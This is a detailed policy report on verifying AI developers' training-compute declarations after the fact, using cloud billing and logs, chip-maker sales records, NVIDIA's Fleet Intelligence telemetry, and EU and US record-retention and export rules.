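# Checking AI training-compute declarations after the fact from cloud and chip provider records

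## Training-compute declarations and the ways to check them afterwards

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. Several governments use this number to decide which models fall under special safety rules, and the European Union expects developers to report it in writing. A declaration is a developer's statement of this number to an authority. Retroactive verification means checking a declaration after training has ended, using evidence stored at the time: the developer's own files, the usage and billing records of the companies that rented out the chips, and the sales records of the companies that made them.

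Suppose a developer puts a language model on the European market in September 2025. In the technical documentation it gives to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, it declares a training compute of 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is 10 per cent below 10^25, the threshold above which the EU attaches extra duties. A year later the AI Office doubts the figure, perhaps because the model performs unusually well for its size, or because a former employee has described a longer training run. By then the chips have long been used for other work, so the AI Office can only check the figure against records.

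The margin in this case is narrower than it looks. A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assumes that the H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 9 × 10^24 operations in about 21 days and pass 10^25 a little over two days later. Records that leave about two days of use uncertain therefore cannot show whether the training passed 10^25 operations.

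### What the figure measures

Much of the confusion in this field comes from two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. FLOP is a quantity, the number of floating-point operations performed, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, likens the quantity to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. A data centre rated at 10^20 FLOP/s could pass the EU's compute threshold in little more than a day at full speed, but it would perform no operations if it stood idle for a year. To calculate the quantity from the rate, an investigator needs to know how many chips ran, for how long, and at what utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they achieved.

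The total also depends on which operations count. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, which the European Commission interprets broadly as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic training data, keeps the best ten and does not make the data publicly accessible, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety evaluations, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and calculations repeated to save memory do not count. A cloud company's usage records do not show which chip use falls into these categories. An authority could therefore find chip use equivalent to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the opening case and still have to accept the declared 9 × 10^24, if evaluations and repeated calculations account for the difference. A developer may also have reached its low figure by leaving out compute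 for synthetic data that it should have counted.

The guidelines also let a developer use any estimation method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and it should document its assumptions. For a reported figure of 9 × 10^24, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. If the true total turns out to be 1.1 × 10^25, the model is above the threshold, but the developer may have made its estimate in good faith. Finding that the developer made a false statement therefore takes more evidence than finding that the model crossed the threshold.

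A declared compute figure can go out of date, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life. It expects developers who start below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to keep tracking their total. If a model's declared figure was correctly given as 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of release, another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training would take it over the threshold.

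### Why laws use compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Legislators want to single out the most capable models, ideally before release, but capability is hard to measure in advance, and compute is easier. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute tracks performance reasonably well, that developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards, and that its cost keeps small companies and universities out of scope. They regard it as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, because it captures only some of the risk and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

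*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the link between the compute of the main training run and a model's abilities had weakened, as developers gained more from later refinement and from letting models compute for longer when answering. It recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the existing one would catch too many older models. The Commission's public guidance page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as under review. Declarations would still need checking if the threshold changed, but the compute level at which a developer has most to gain from declaring a low figure would change too.

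### Who must declare what

**European Union.** The European Commission's *Article 51* (online text following the consolidated Act as at 27 July 2026) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and to include the information needed to demonstrate this. Article 52 does not mention a FLOP figure, but the 2025 guidelines call for a compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

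A developer below the notification threshold sends no such notification, so the 9 × 10^24 in the opening case would instead be recorded under a separate duty that Erben and colleagues point to. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the computational resources used in training, but has to give that documentation to the AI Office only on request. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines note an exemption for some free and open-source models below the notification threshold, whose developers may have no figure on file.

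These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

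California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define the frontier models they cover by a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature had used the same number in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The New York law is not yet in effect; Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that it starts on 1 January 2027. Under either law, crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige a developer to file a FLOP figure. This makes verification considerably different from the EU. A developer that considers itself below 10^26 has no number to submit, so a later check would have to establish whether it was in fact below the threshold, without a declared figure to test.

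In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It contained what Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty.

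### What checking afterwards involves

Retroactive verification differs from live monitoring, in which an authority or intermediary watches computing as it happens or controls access to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one such system, where a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. Other proposals would build measuring devices into the chips. The board reports that expert opinion on these devices ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

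Live monitoring can stop a training run, but it has to be in place before the run begins, when compute figures are still forecasts. EU developers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. Erben and colleagues observe that the final amount is known with certainty only when training is complete, typically two to six months later. An after-the-fact check can compare the declaration with what happened, but it comes too late to stop the run and depends on what people chose to record and have not yet deleted.

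A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if what the developer declared is true, for example that the run it described really used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It is complete if the developer left nothing out. The developer in the opening case might have reported one run accurately but omitted another that continued training the same model on a different company's chips. To test correctness, an investigator looks for records of the declared run. To test completeness, the investigator has to start from the chips and their users and look for large amounts of computing that no declaration covers. This is much harder because there is no obvious point at which to stop looking.

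Time limits these searches in three separate respects:

- The retention period is how long somebody keeps a record before they may delete it.
- The look-back period is how far into the past an authority may reach when it demands records or brings a case.
- The audit window is the stretch of time that a single audit covers.

The look-back period, the time providers keep their records, and the period auditors examine are separate limits. People often confuse them, which can leave gaps in a check. If the AI Office could look back five years but the company that rented out the chips deleted detailed usage logs after six months, the logs would be gone before anyone had a doubt, and only the invoices would be left to check. If the logs survived but the auditors examined a window of 90 days, half of a six-month training run would fall outside it. The auditors could confirm every figure they saw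 without learning the total.

### Who holds the evidence

The developer knows the most about a training run. It has the model's design, the amount of training data, the code and the logs, and can calculate the compute from them in more than one way. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require two estimates, one from the hardware used and one from the size of the model and its data, and compare them. This would cost little, and the Commission already has the powers to do it. But the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, and the study treats a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The opening case depends on a difference of about 11 per cent, which is much smaller than either. Both estimates also come from the developer, and a developer that wanted to mislead would make sure they agreed, so the study concedes that the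 comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting.

The second holder is the compute provider, a company that rents computing capacity to customers. (The AI Act uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model.) Compute providers include large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and neoclouds, which are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. To bill customers and monitor performance, they already collect data on which chips a customer had, how the chips were connected and how long they ran.

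The provider's records are stronger evidence than the developer's own. A developer near a threshold gains from declaring a low figure, but a provider that charges by the hour has no reason to record fewer hours than it supplied, and the customer has good reason to object if it is billed for more. The provider also made the records as part of its normal business, before anyone disputed the declaration. To falsify them afterwards, the developer would need the provider's help, and the payments would have to match the altered records. The UN board says more generally that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight.

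A compute provider's records show how much computing a customer had available or used. Without finer data on the workload, they give only an upper bound on the compute used in a training run. A developer can also split a run between several providers, so no single provider's records cover all of it. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and they found it unclear whether the Act gives the Commission authority to obtain cloud data.

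The chip maker is the party least directly involved in a training run. Its sales records can show who acquired how many chips and when, which helps an authority find owners of large clusters that have declared nothing. The records are little help in checking a declaration about any one model. Meta, for example, publicly announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. On the Commission's assumptions about that chip, a fleet of this size working on a single run would perform 10^25 operations in about sixteen hours, so proof of ownership could never show whether a run declared at 9 × 10^24 operations was in fact slightly larger. Yet when a developer trains on its own chips, or belongs to the same company as its cloud provider, there is no independent compute provider to ask, and the chip maker may be the only outsider with any record.

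## The records that clouds, chip makers and developers hold

A large training run on rented chips leaves records, from the contract before it to the electricity bill after it. These records differ in who keeps them, how closely they describe the training and how long they last.

Much of the public evidence on what compute providers collect comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on the privacy policies of six large and small providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and on six interviews from the winter of 2023–24. It found that providers already collect customer details, billing data and measurements of whole clusters, and that some also measure individual machines. They do not normally collect the customer's code, training data or training settings. The paper gives no fixed storage times, reporting only that providers keep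 records for as long as regulations or their own business needs require.

### Contracts, identity files and invoices

The contract names the customer, the type and number of chips, and the rental dates. The provider also holds an identity file, which can include legal names, government identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the internet addresses from which users logged in. An authority can use these records to find out whom to question. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information, and a shell company may sign on behalf of the real user. Neither the contract nor the identity file shows what the chips did. Companies usually keep both for years for tax purposes and in case of a dispute, but the legal minimum differs from country to country.

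Invoices show how many chip-hours the developer rented under the contract, where one chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to tamper with billing data, more so than with any other data in their study. How much an invoice shows about a training run depends on how the developer rented the chips, because providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and reserved machines in units from days to months.

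Under the Commission's assumptions about the H100, the 9 × 10^24 operations declared in the opening case take about 5.1 million chip-hours, and reaching the 10^25 threshold takes about 5.6 million. If the developer reserved 10,000 chips for 30 days, the invoice shows 7.2 million chip-hours. That is enough for either total, so the developer could have crossed the threshold, but the invoice doesn't show whether it did. An invoice for 5.2 million chip-hours would support the declaration, provided that the chips ran no faster than the Commission assumes and the developer rented no chips elsewhere.

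### Allocation, scheduler and administrative logs

To find out what happened within those 30 days, an investigator needs logs.

**Allocation logs** show which physical machines the provider assigned to which customer, and when. The provider keeps them to run its data centres and bill correctly. Combined with a plan of the network, they show whether the machines could have worked together on one training run. Ten thousand chips on one fast network could train a large model, which would be difficult with the same number spread over twenty sites. The logs do not show whether the customer used the machines. None of the large cloud providers publishes how long it keeps its internal copies.

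**Job-scheduler logs** are more informative. A scheduler is the software that divides a cluster among the jobs waiting to run. Its log typically lists each job's name, owner, start time, end time and number of chips. The developer in the opening case could use this log to show that one job ran for 21 days and that safety evaluations took up the rest of the month. But the developer usually runs the scheduler on the machines it rents, so the log is the developer's own evidence, and its staff choose the job names. The provider holds a copy only if it runs the scheduler as a service.

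How long scheduler logs last depends on the software. Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, keeps job records indefinitely by default once an administrator has turned on job accounting. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software on clusters, deletes its event records after one hour, so they are lost unless somebody exports them first.

**Administrative logs** list the actions people and programs take in a cloud account, such as creating machines, changing permissions or deleting storage. Examples are AWS CloudTrail and the Microsoft Azure Activity Log. The provider generates the entries, and customers cannot edit the standard copy. The logs can show who ordered a cluster, when it was created and shut down, and that somebody deleted training logs after an authority asked about them. They do not show the calculations inside a machine, so a cluster that trained a model for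 three weeks without any change to its set-up may leave almost no entries between the first day and the last.

### Chip telemetry, network traffic and power

Telemetry is the stream of readings that chips and servers produce while they work, such as temperature, memory use and activity. It is the closest a provider can get to measuring computation without looking at the customer's code. Heim and colleagues point out that chips contain counters for the instructions they execute, although reading them may require the chip maker's software. Some providers collect readings from each machine to keep their service reliable, but in other cases the customer has to set up the collection. According to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, a customer who wants chip readings in AWS's monitoring service has to configure a software agent on the server. A developer that never did so may have left no chip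 readings there.

The "GPU utilization" figure that AWS collects is the percentage of time in which the chip was running at least one program. A compute estimate needs the share of the chip's possible operations that it performed, which may be only a third even if the chip is busy all day. An investigator who multiplied peak speed by a "utilization" of 98 per cent would therefore overstate the total, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Readings from the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in training, give a better estimate.

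Network records show how much data moved between machines, and between the cluster and the outside world. Heavy traffic within a group of machines suggests that they were working on the same job. Traffic leaving the cluster may reveal that machines elsewhere took part, which matters if a developer has split a run between two providers. Providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so monthly totals may survive with the invoices. On the large clouds, logs of individual connections exist only if the customer switches them on. The volume of data alone does not show whether a transfer was a copy of the training data or of the finished model.

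Power readings are useful when nothing better exists. A machine draws much more power when working than when idle, and the data-centre operator usually measures this for cooling and maintenance. But Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so estimates must be calibrated for each device. A reading for a whole building also combines the power used by all its tenants. Power data can therefore show that a cluster was busy for three weeks, but can hardly show whether it performed 9 × 10^24 or 10^25 operations.

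### How long the clouds keep records by default

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure set default storage times for the records that customers can see in their accounts. The table lists their 2025 defaults, along with those of Slurm and Kubernetes. Any of these may have changed since, but for a run in 2025, that year's defaults are the first to check.

| Record | Default storage time | Outlasts a year? |
|---|---|---|
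| Kubernetes event records | 1 hour | No |
| AWS metrics, one-minute readings | 15 days | No |
| Google Cloud metrics, full detail | 6 weeks | No |
| AWS metrics, five-minute values | 63 days | No |
| AWS administrative log (CloudTrail event history) | 90 days | No |
| Azure administrative log (Activity Log) | 90 days | No |
| Azure metrics | 93 days | No |
| Google Cloud administrative log (Admin Activity) | 400 days | Yes, by five weeks |
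| AWS cost data in the Cost Explorer tool | Current month and the 13 before it | Yes |
| AWS metrics, hourly values | 455 days | Yes, by three months |
| Google Cloud metrics, ten-minute values | 24 months | Yes |
| Azure cost data, by export | Up to 7 years | Yes |
| Google Cloud cost data exported to the customer's database | Until the customer deletes them | Yes |
| Slurm job records | No automatic deletion | Yes |

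Suppose the run in the opening case lasted from 1 to 22 July 2025, and the AI Office sent its first letter asking about it on 1 September 2026. If the developer had used AWS, the one-minute readings would have expired in August 2025 and the administrative log in October. The hourly values would still exist, but the oldest would expire four weeks after the letter. On Google Cloud, the last administrative entries from the run would have expired six days before the letter, while the ten-minute metrics would last until the summer of 2027. On Azure, only the cost data would remain.

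Hourly averages add up to the same total activity as readings taken every minute. The loss of detail matters less for that total than for workload classification, which relies on short-term patterns to tell training from other uses.

Records may outlast these defaults. A customer can copy its logs to its own storage and keep them indefinitely, and many large companies do so for security reasons. The provider may also keep internal copies for billing and maintenance after the customer can no longer see them. But Heim and colleagues note that no major provider has made public its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. An authority that wants those copies has to ask each company what it still has, and it should ask early.

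### What encryption and confidential computing hide

Cloud providers will not access customer data without permission unless they have to maintain the cluster or the law compels them. Customers can also encrypt data in storage and in transit, so that the provider holds only files it cannot read. Heim and colleagues conclude that without access to code and data, a provider cannot currently verify which dataset a developer used, how the developer designed the model, or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation.

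Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a chip is working on them, because the chip has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing protects them with a trusted execution environment, an area inside the processor that shields code and data even from the provider while the program runs. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature. A provider whose customer uses it cannot look into the machine's memory to find out how large a model is, but it still knows from its own allocation and billing systems how many machines the customer had and for how long.

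These protections therefore hide the purpose of the computing from an authority more than they hide its quantity. In the opening case, the provider could confirm the chip-hours but not whether some of them went to safety evaluations, which do not count.

The same technology could also help a developer prove that its declaration is true. The protected area can issue a signed statement about the program inside it, for example that it ran a certain evaluation, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues mention early work on extending this to the quantity of compute used in training, but say the techniques are not yet fully validated in production. A developer would also need to set up such a system before the run, because it could not produce the statement afterwards for a run that took place without the system.

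### What chip makers record

A chip maker's sales records list the buyer, quantity and date, and can also include each chip's serial number. When an owner returns a faulty chip under warranty, the maker learns who has it perhaps two years after the sale.

NVIDIA, which designs the H100, sells many of its chips through server makers and resellers, so the first buyer is often not the company that uses the chip. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that one of these sellers, International Computer Concepts in Illinois, has set up a hub in Malaysia to serve customers in the region. An investigator may need files from several companies to follow a chip from factory to data centre. NVIDIA says that it also visits customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there. A visit confirms only where the products are on that day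 and gives no information about training. Chip makers do not publish a standard storage time for sales files, but they probably keep them for years, like other commercial records.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Until recently, a chip maker had little information about a chip after delivery. NVIDIA now receives more from owners who use Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service it introduced in 2025. The owner installs a software agent on each server, which sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and sees the results in an online portal. In its technical post of May 2026, NVIDIA says that the agent is read-only, meaning that it does not change the server's configuration, and that the company has published the source code so that customers can inspect what the agent collects.

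NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data item by item. For each machine, the agent reports a permanent identifier, the public and private internet addresses, the time of the last restart, and the model and serial number of every chip. It then sends a continuing series of measurements, including:

- how much of the time the chip's processing units and tensor cores were active, with separate figures for different number formats;
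- memory in use, and the amount of data moving between chips;
- power draw, and total energy used since the driver last started;
- temperatures, errors and signs of wear.

The list contains no job names, code, training data or names of the people renting the machine, but Fleet Intelligence still records considerably more than identity, location and condition. If the 10,000 chips in the opening case had been enrolled, the data could show whether their tensor cores were busy with half-precision arithmetic, a common format in training, for 21 days or 24. An investigator could use this to estimate compute, but not to identify the model or the customer.

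NVIDIA does publish a storage period. According to NVIDIA's *Settings*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this. The default would be too short in the example above, where the AI Office asks its first question after 14 months. The owner of the chips also chooses the period, which is a weakness because the owner may be the party under investigation.

The owner can also limit the record by removing a machine from the service. NVIDIA's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, gives a command for this, after which the agent stops sending data until somebody enrols the machine again. The service tracks its last contact with each machine, so if thousands of chips suddenly stopped reporting, that should be noticeable while the earlier data exist. But there could be an innocent cause, such as maintenance or a move to another site.

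Software faults can also make the data wrong. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention an early fault that produced duplicate serial numbers for the newer GB200. NVIDIA has fixed it, but an investigator counting chips by serial number would want to know which version was running. Customers can now request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature, which makes later changes detectable. The service can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so measurements from H100s lack this check.

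### The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States

NVIDIA first presented the service as optional, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, as part of an effort to stop people smuggling chips into countries that US export rules exclude. These customers can then show the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. NVIDIA also said it would apply the bureau's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

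NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that no outsider has checked this number and that NVIDIA gave no total to compare it with. The claimed figure is less than a third of the 350,000 H100s that Meta alone said it was acquiring.

The requirement could still be important for the EU, because neoclouds based in Europe count as non-US. If they enrol their chips, a company outside the rental contract will hold usage data about training runs in Europe. But NVIDIA has not given a start date or a list of chip models, and has disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The announced purpose is export control, and Voltgrid News found nothing in the release on whether the bureau will receive data outside audits. It is even less clear whether an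 authority that checks compute declarations could obtain that data.

The location data would add little to such a check. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing signals between a chip and known servers can locate the chip to within about 20 miles at best. That may reveal a chip in the wrong country, but a remote customer can train a model on a chip that never moves. The activity and energy readings are more useful for checking compute declarations, but NVIDIA has not said whether neoclouds under the requirement must keep them for any minimum period.

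### Developers that own their data centres

Frontier AI developers are often not independent of their compute providers. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at or with hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data-centre fleets. Google and Meta train models in their own facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on large cloud companies that also invest in them, so real contracts and invoices exist, but the provider is less independent.

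A developer that trains in its own data centre has internal usage records instead of invoices, because a large company must ration its chips among teams. Its schedulers log jobs, its engineers monitor the machines, and its finance department may charge each team for the chip-hours it uses. These records can be as detailed as a cloud provider's, or more so, since the company has no customer's privacy to protect. But the management that signed the declaration controls all of these records and decides when to delete them.

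Heim and colleagues propose treating such companies as compute providers too, so that a developer cannot avoid keeping records by calling its usage internal. That would ensure that the records exist, and an authority could require a standard format and storage time, but the records would still come from the developer being checked.

Outsiders hold only some of the relevant records. The electricity supplier has meter readings that the developer cannot alter, but they are too coarse to settle a close case. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so at the Commission's assumed speed, the chips alone use roughly 0.4 gigawatt-hours more for 10^25 operations than for 9 × 10^24. A site drawing 100 megawatts uses that much in about four hours. The chip maker can confirm how many chips the developer bought. This evidence is weaker for Google, which trains on chips of its own design, because the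 count has to come from Google or its manufacturers.

Fleet Intelligence could partly fill the gap. NVIDIA offers it to companies that run their own infrastructure, and a developer that enrolled its chips would place activity data with an outside company. However, the November 2026 requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States. A developer with its own data centre can decline to enrol, or enrol and shorten the storage period.

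## What the law requires to be kept, and for how long

Companies choose how long their cloud and monitoring software stores records, but a legal retention duty sets a minimum. How much the duty helps in checking a compute declaration depends on whom it binds, which records it covers, how long the retention period is and when it begins. For example, a five-year period that begins when a chip is sold can end while the chip is still training models, so a two-year period that begins when a customer's account closes may in practice last longer.

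Providers' records of the total computing each customer used would be the most useful. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed rules that come close to requiring providers to keep them.

### The know-your-customer proposal of 2023

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must. Know-your-customer rules require businesses to identify their customers and keep evidence of who they are. Microsoft had already called for such rules in AI, and Egan and Heim described what providers would have to do. Their scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at the level of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

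Above that threshold, a provider would verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also keep records of the computing it had supplied or refused to supply. Records of refusals are useful because a customer that one provider turned away may have gone to another. The list of duties does not include a retention period.

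Egan and Heim want providers to convert the chip-hours they bill into a running total of operations and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that they finish the identity checks before a customer crosses it. The running total would also be the record an authority needs later. In the opening case, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the 80 per cent warning would have come after about 19 days of training.

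The total would still be an upper bound on training compute. Egan and Heim note that developers also use rented chips for experiments, so a customer's total may be two to four times the compute used for the actual training. They expected this to matter little because most customers would be far below or far above the threshold, but the developer in the opening case is only 10 per cent below it.

### The US cloud proposal of January 2024

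The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in a 2024 draft regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The draft implemented two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on identifying foreign cloud customers and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. One reason given for the 2021 order, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance Scrutiny on Foreign Access to US Infrastructure*, was the difficulty of obtaining information through legal process before someone destroys the evidence.

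The draft would have applied to US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and required them to impose the same duties on their foreign resellers. For every foreign customer, the provider would have had to record the identifying information it collected, the documents it relied on and how it resolved any discrepancies. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. US banks, by comparison, must keep a customer's identity details for five years after the account closes.

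If the developer in the opening case had closed its account at the end of July 2025, the provider could have deleted the identity file in August 2027, eleven months after the AI Office's first letter. If the developer had kept using the account, the two-year retention period would not have started.

The draft also required a report within 15 days whenever a provider knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included:

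- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- the model of chip;
- the customer's name, address and means of payment;
- the internet addresses used for access, with the date and time of each access.

Of the US federal texts discussed here, the draft came closest to creating a record of each customer's training compute. But the compute figure would often have been a forecast, because a provider that reports 15 days after signing a contract cannot know the final total. The draft required corrections only to reports that were inaccurate when filed, so if a run grew later, the old figure could have stayed on file unless the bureau asked for more information. The draft also set no retention period for the provider's own copy.

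The reporting duty did not cover US customers. The bureau also left the technical criteria for a large model to a later rule. The run in the opening case would have been far too small to report under the provisional threshold in Executive Order 14110.

The draft never became law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025. The training reports lost their legal basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The customer identification duty rests on the 2021 order from President Trump's first term, so the department could in principle still finalize that part.

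The training reports had already drawn objections. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported customer identification but advised the bureau to delay requiring the reports until allied countries adopted matching rules. A foreign developer could otherwise rent from a provider elsewhere.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, raises a constitutional problem with the 2024 draft. The draft would have made providers judge what a model might be capable of, which could force them to look into customers' private data. Lu considers it permissible to require reports of objective measures, such as processing power used or training duration. On her analysis, a duty to keep only compute totals would be easier to defend in a US court than the draft.

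### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to keep records for seven years, the longest period any of these texts proposed for compute providers. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed the European Commission assumes for them. A provider whose largest cluster was the 10,000 chips in the opening case would have had no duties under this part of the bill.

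The duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep the internet addresses the customer logged in from, with dates and times.

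The bill required operators to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" under these provisions for seven years, but did not specify when the seven years began. It also did not expressly require operators to record how many operations a customer had used. An operator would almost certainly have had to estimate that number to decide whether the duties applied, so its records would probably have included the estimate. After the veto, California's legislature passed SB 53 without the cluster provisions.

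### What US export rules preserve

The main US record-retention duty in force concerns exports of goods, including chips. *Part 762* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a transaction the regulations cover. It also applies to anyone, in the United States or abroad, whom another export provision requires to keep records. Both groups must keep documents including contracts, correspondence, notes, account books and financial records. Sales summaries and most warranty certificates are exempt.

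Records must be kept for five years from the latest of the export, any re-export or diversion that the party knows of, and the end of the transaction. If a chip maker shipped H100s to a European data centre in January 2024 and the transaction ended then, it could discard the records in January 2029. The chips might still be in use, and a model trained on them in late 2028 would be only weeks old. If the maker learned in 2027 that the owner had resold the chips to another country, the five years would start again.

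Once the bureau or another government agency asks for a record, even informally, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even if the five years are already over. A request from the EU's AI Office probably would not have the same effect, because the provision appears to refer to US agencies.

These files rarely contain anything about training. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the bureau that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. So when a Frankfurt cloud company rented H100s to a French developer, part 762 did not apply to the rental records, even if it applied to the shipment of the chips. A sale from a US warehouse to a US data centre is not an export, so it normally leaves no such file.

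### The January 2026 chip-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, allows exporters to seek case-by-case approval to ship chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China and Macau. Previously, the bureau presumed that it would refuse such applications.

An exporter that wants such a review must give the bureau a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures. It must also list any customers expected to use the chips remotely who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

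The list names intended users at the time of the application. It does not state how much computing each will receive, and it may omit customers who sign up later. The rule sets no retention period of its own, but the bureau's paperwork estimate refers to the existing five-year record-keeping duty, and part 762 covers documents that support a licence application.

In the application, the exporter must also tell the US government how many units of the same chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must show that exports to China and Macau amount to no more than half of those domestic shipments, measured in total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. The domestic total for each chip model could help with compute accounting, and ordinary export files do not provide it. However, it combines all buyers, so it does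 not show which of them trained a model.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, an interim final rule has applied export controls to the remote use of chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single site or several linked ones.

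An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Like FLOP/s, TPP measures a rate. On the Commission's assumptions, 760 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, so a customer could stay below the US limit and still cross the EU threshold.

A data-centre operator now has good reason to record how much capacity each customer from these countries can use, since it may need to show that it stayed below the limit. It has no such reason for other customers. The limit does not depend on how many operations any customer performed.

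Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The restrictions extend to services that pass through intermediaries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and operators are therefore likely to need more information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to.

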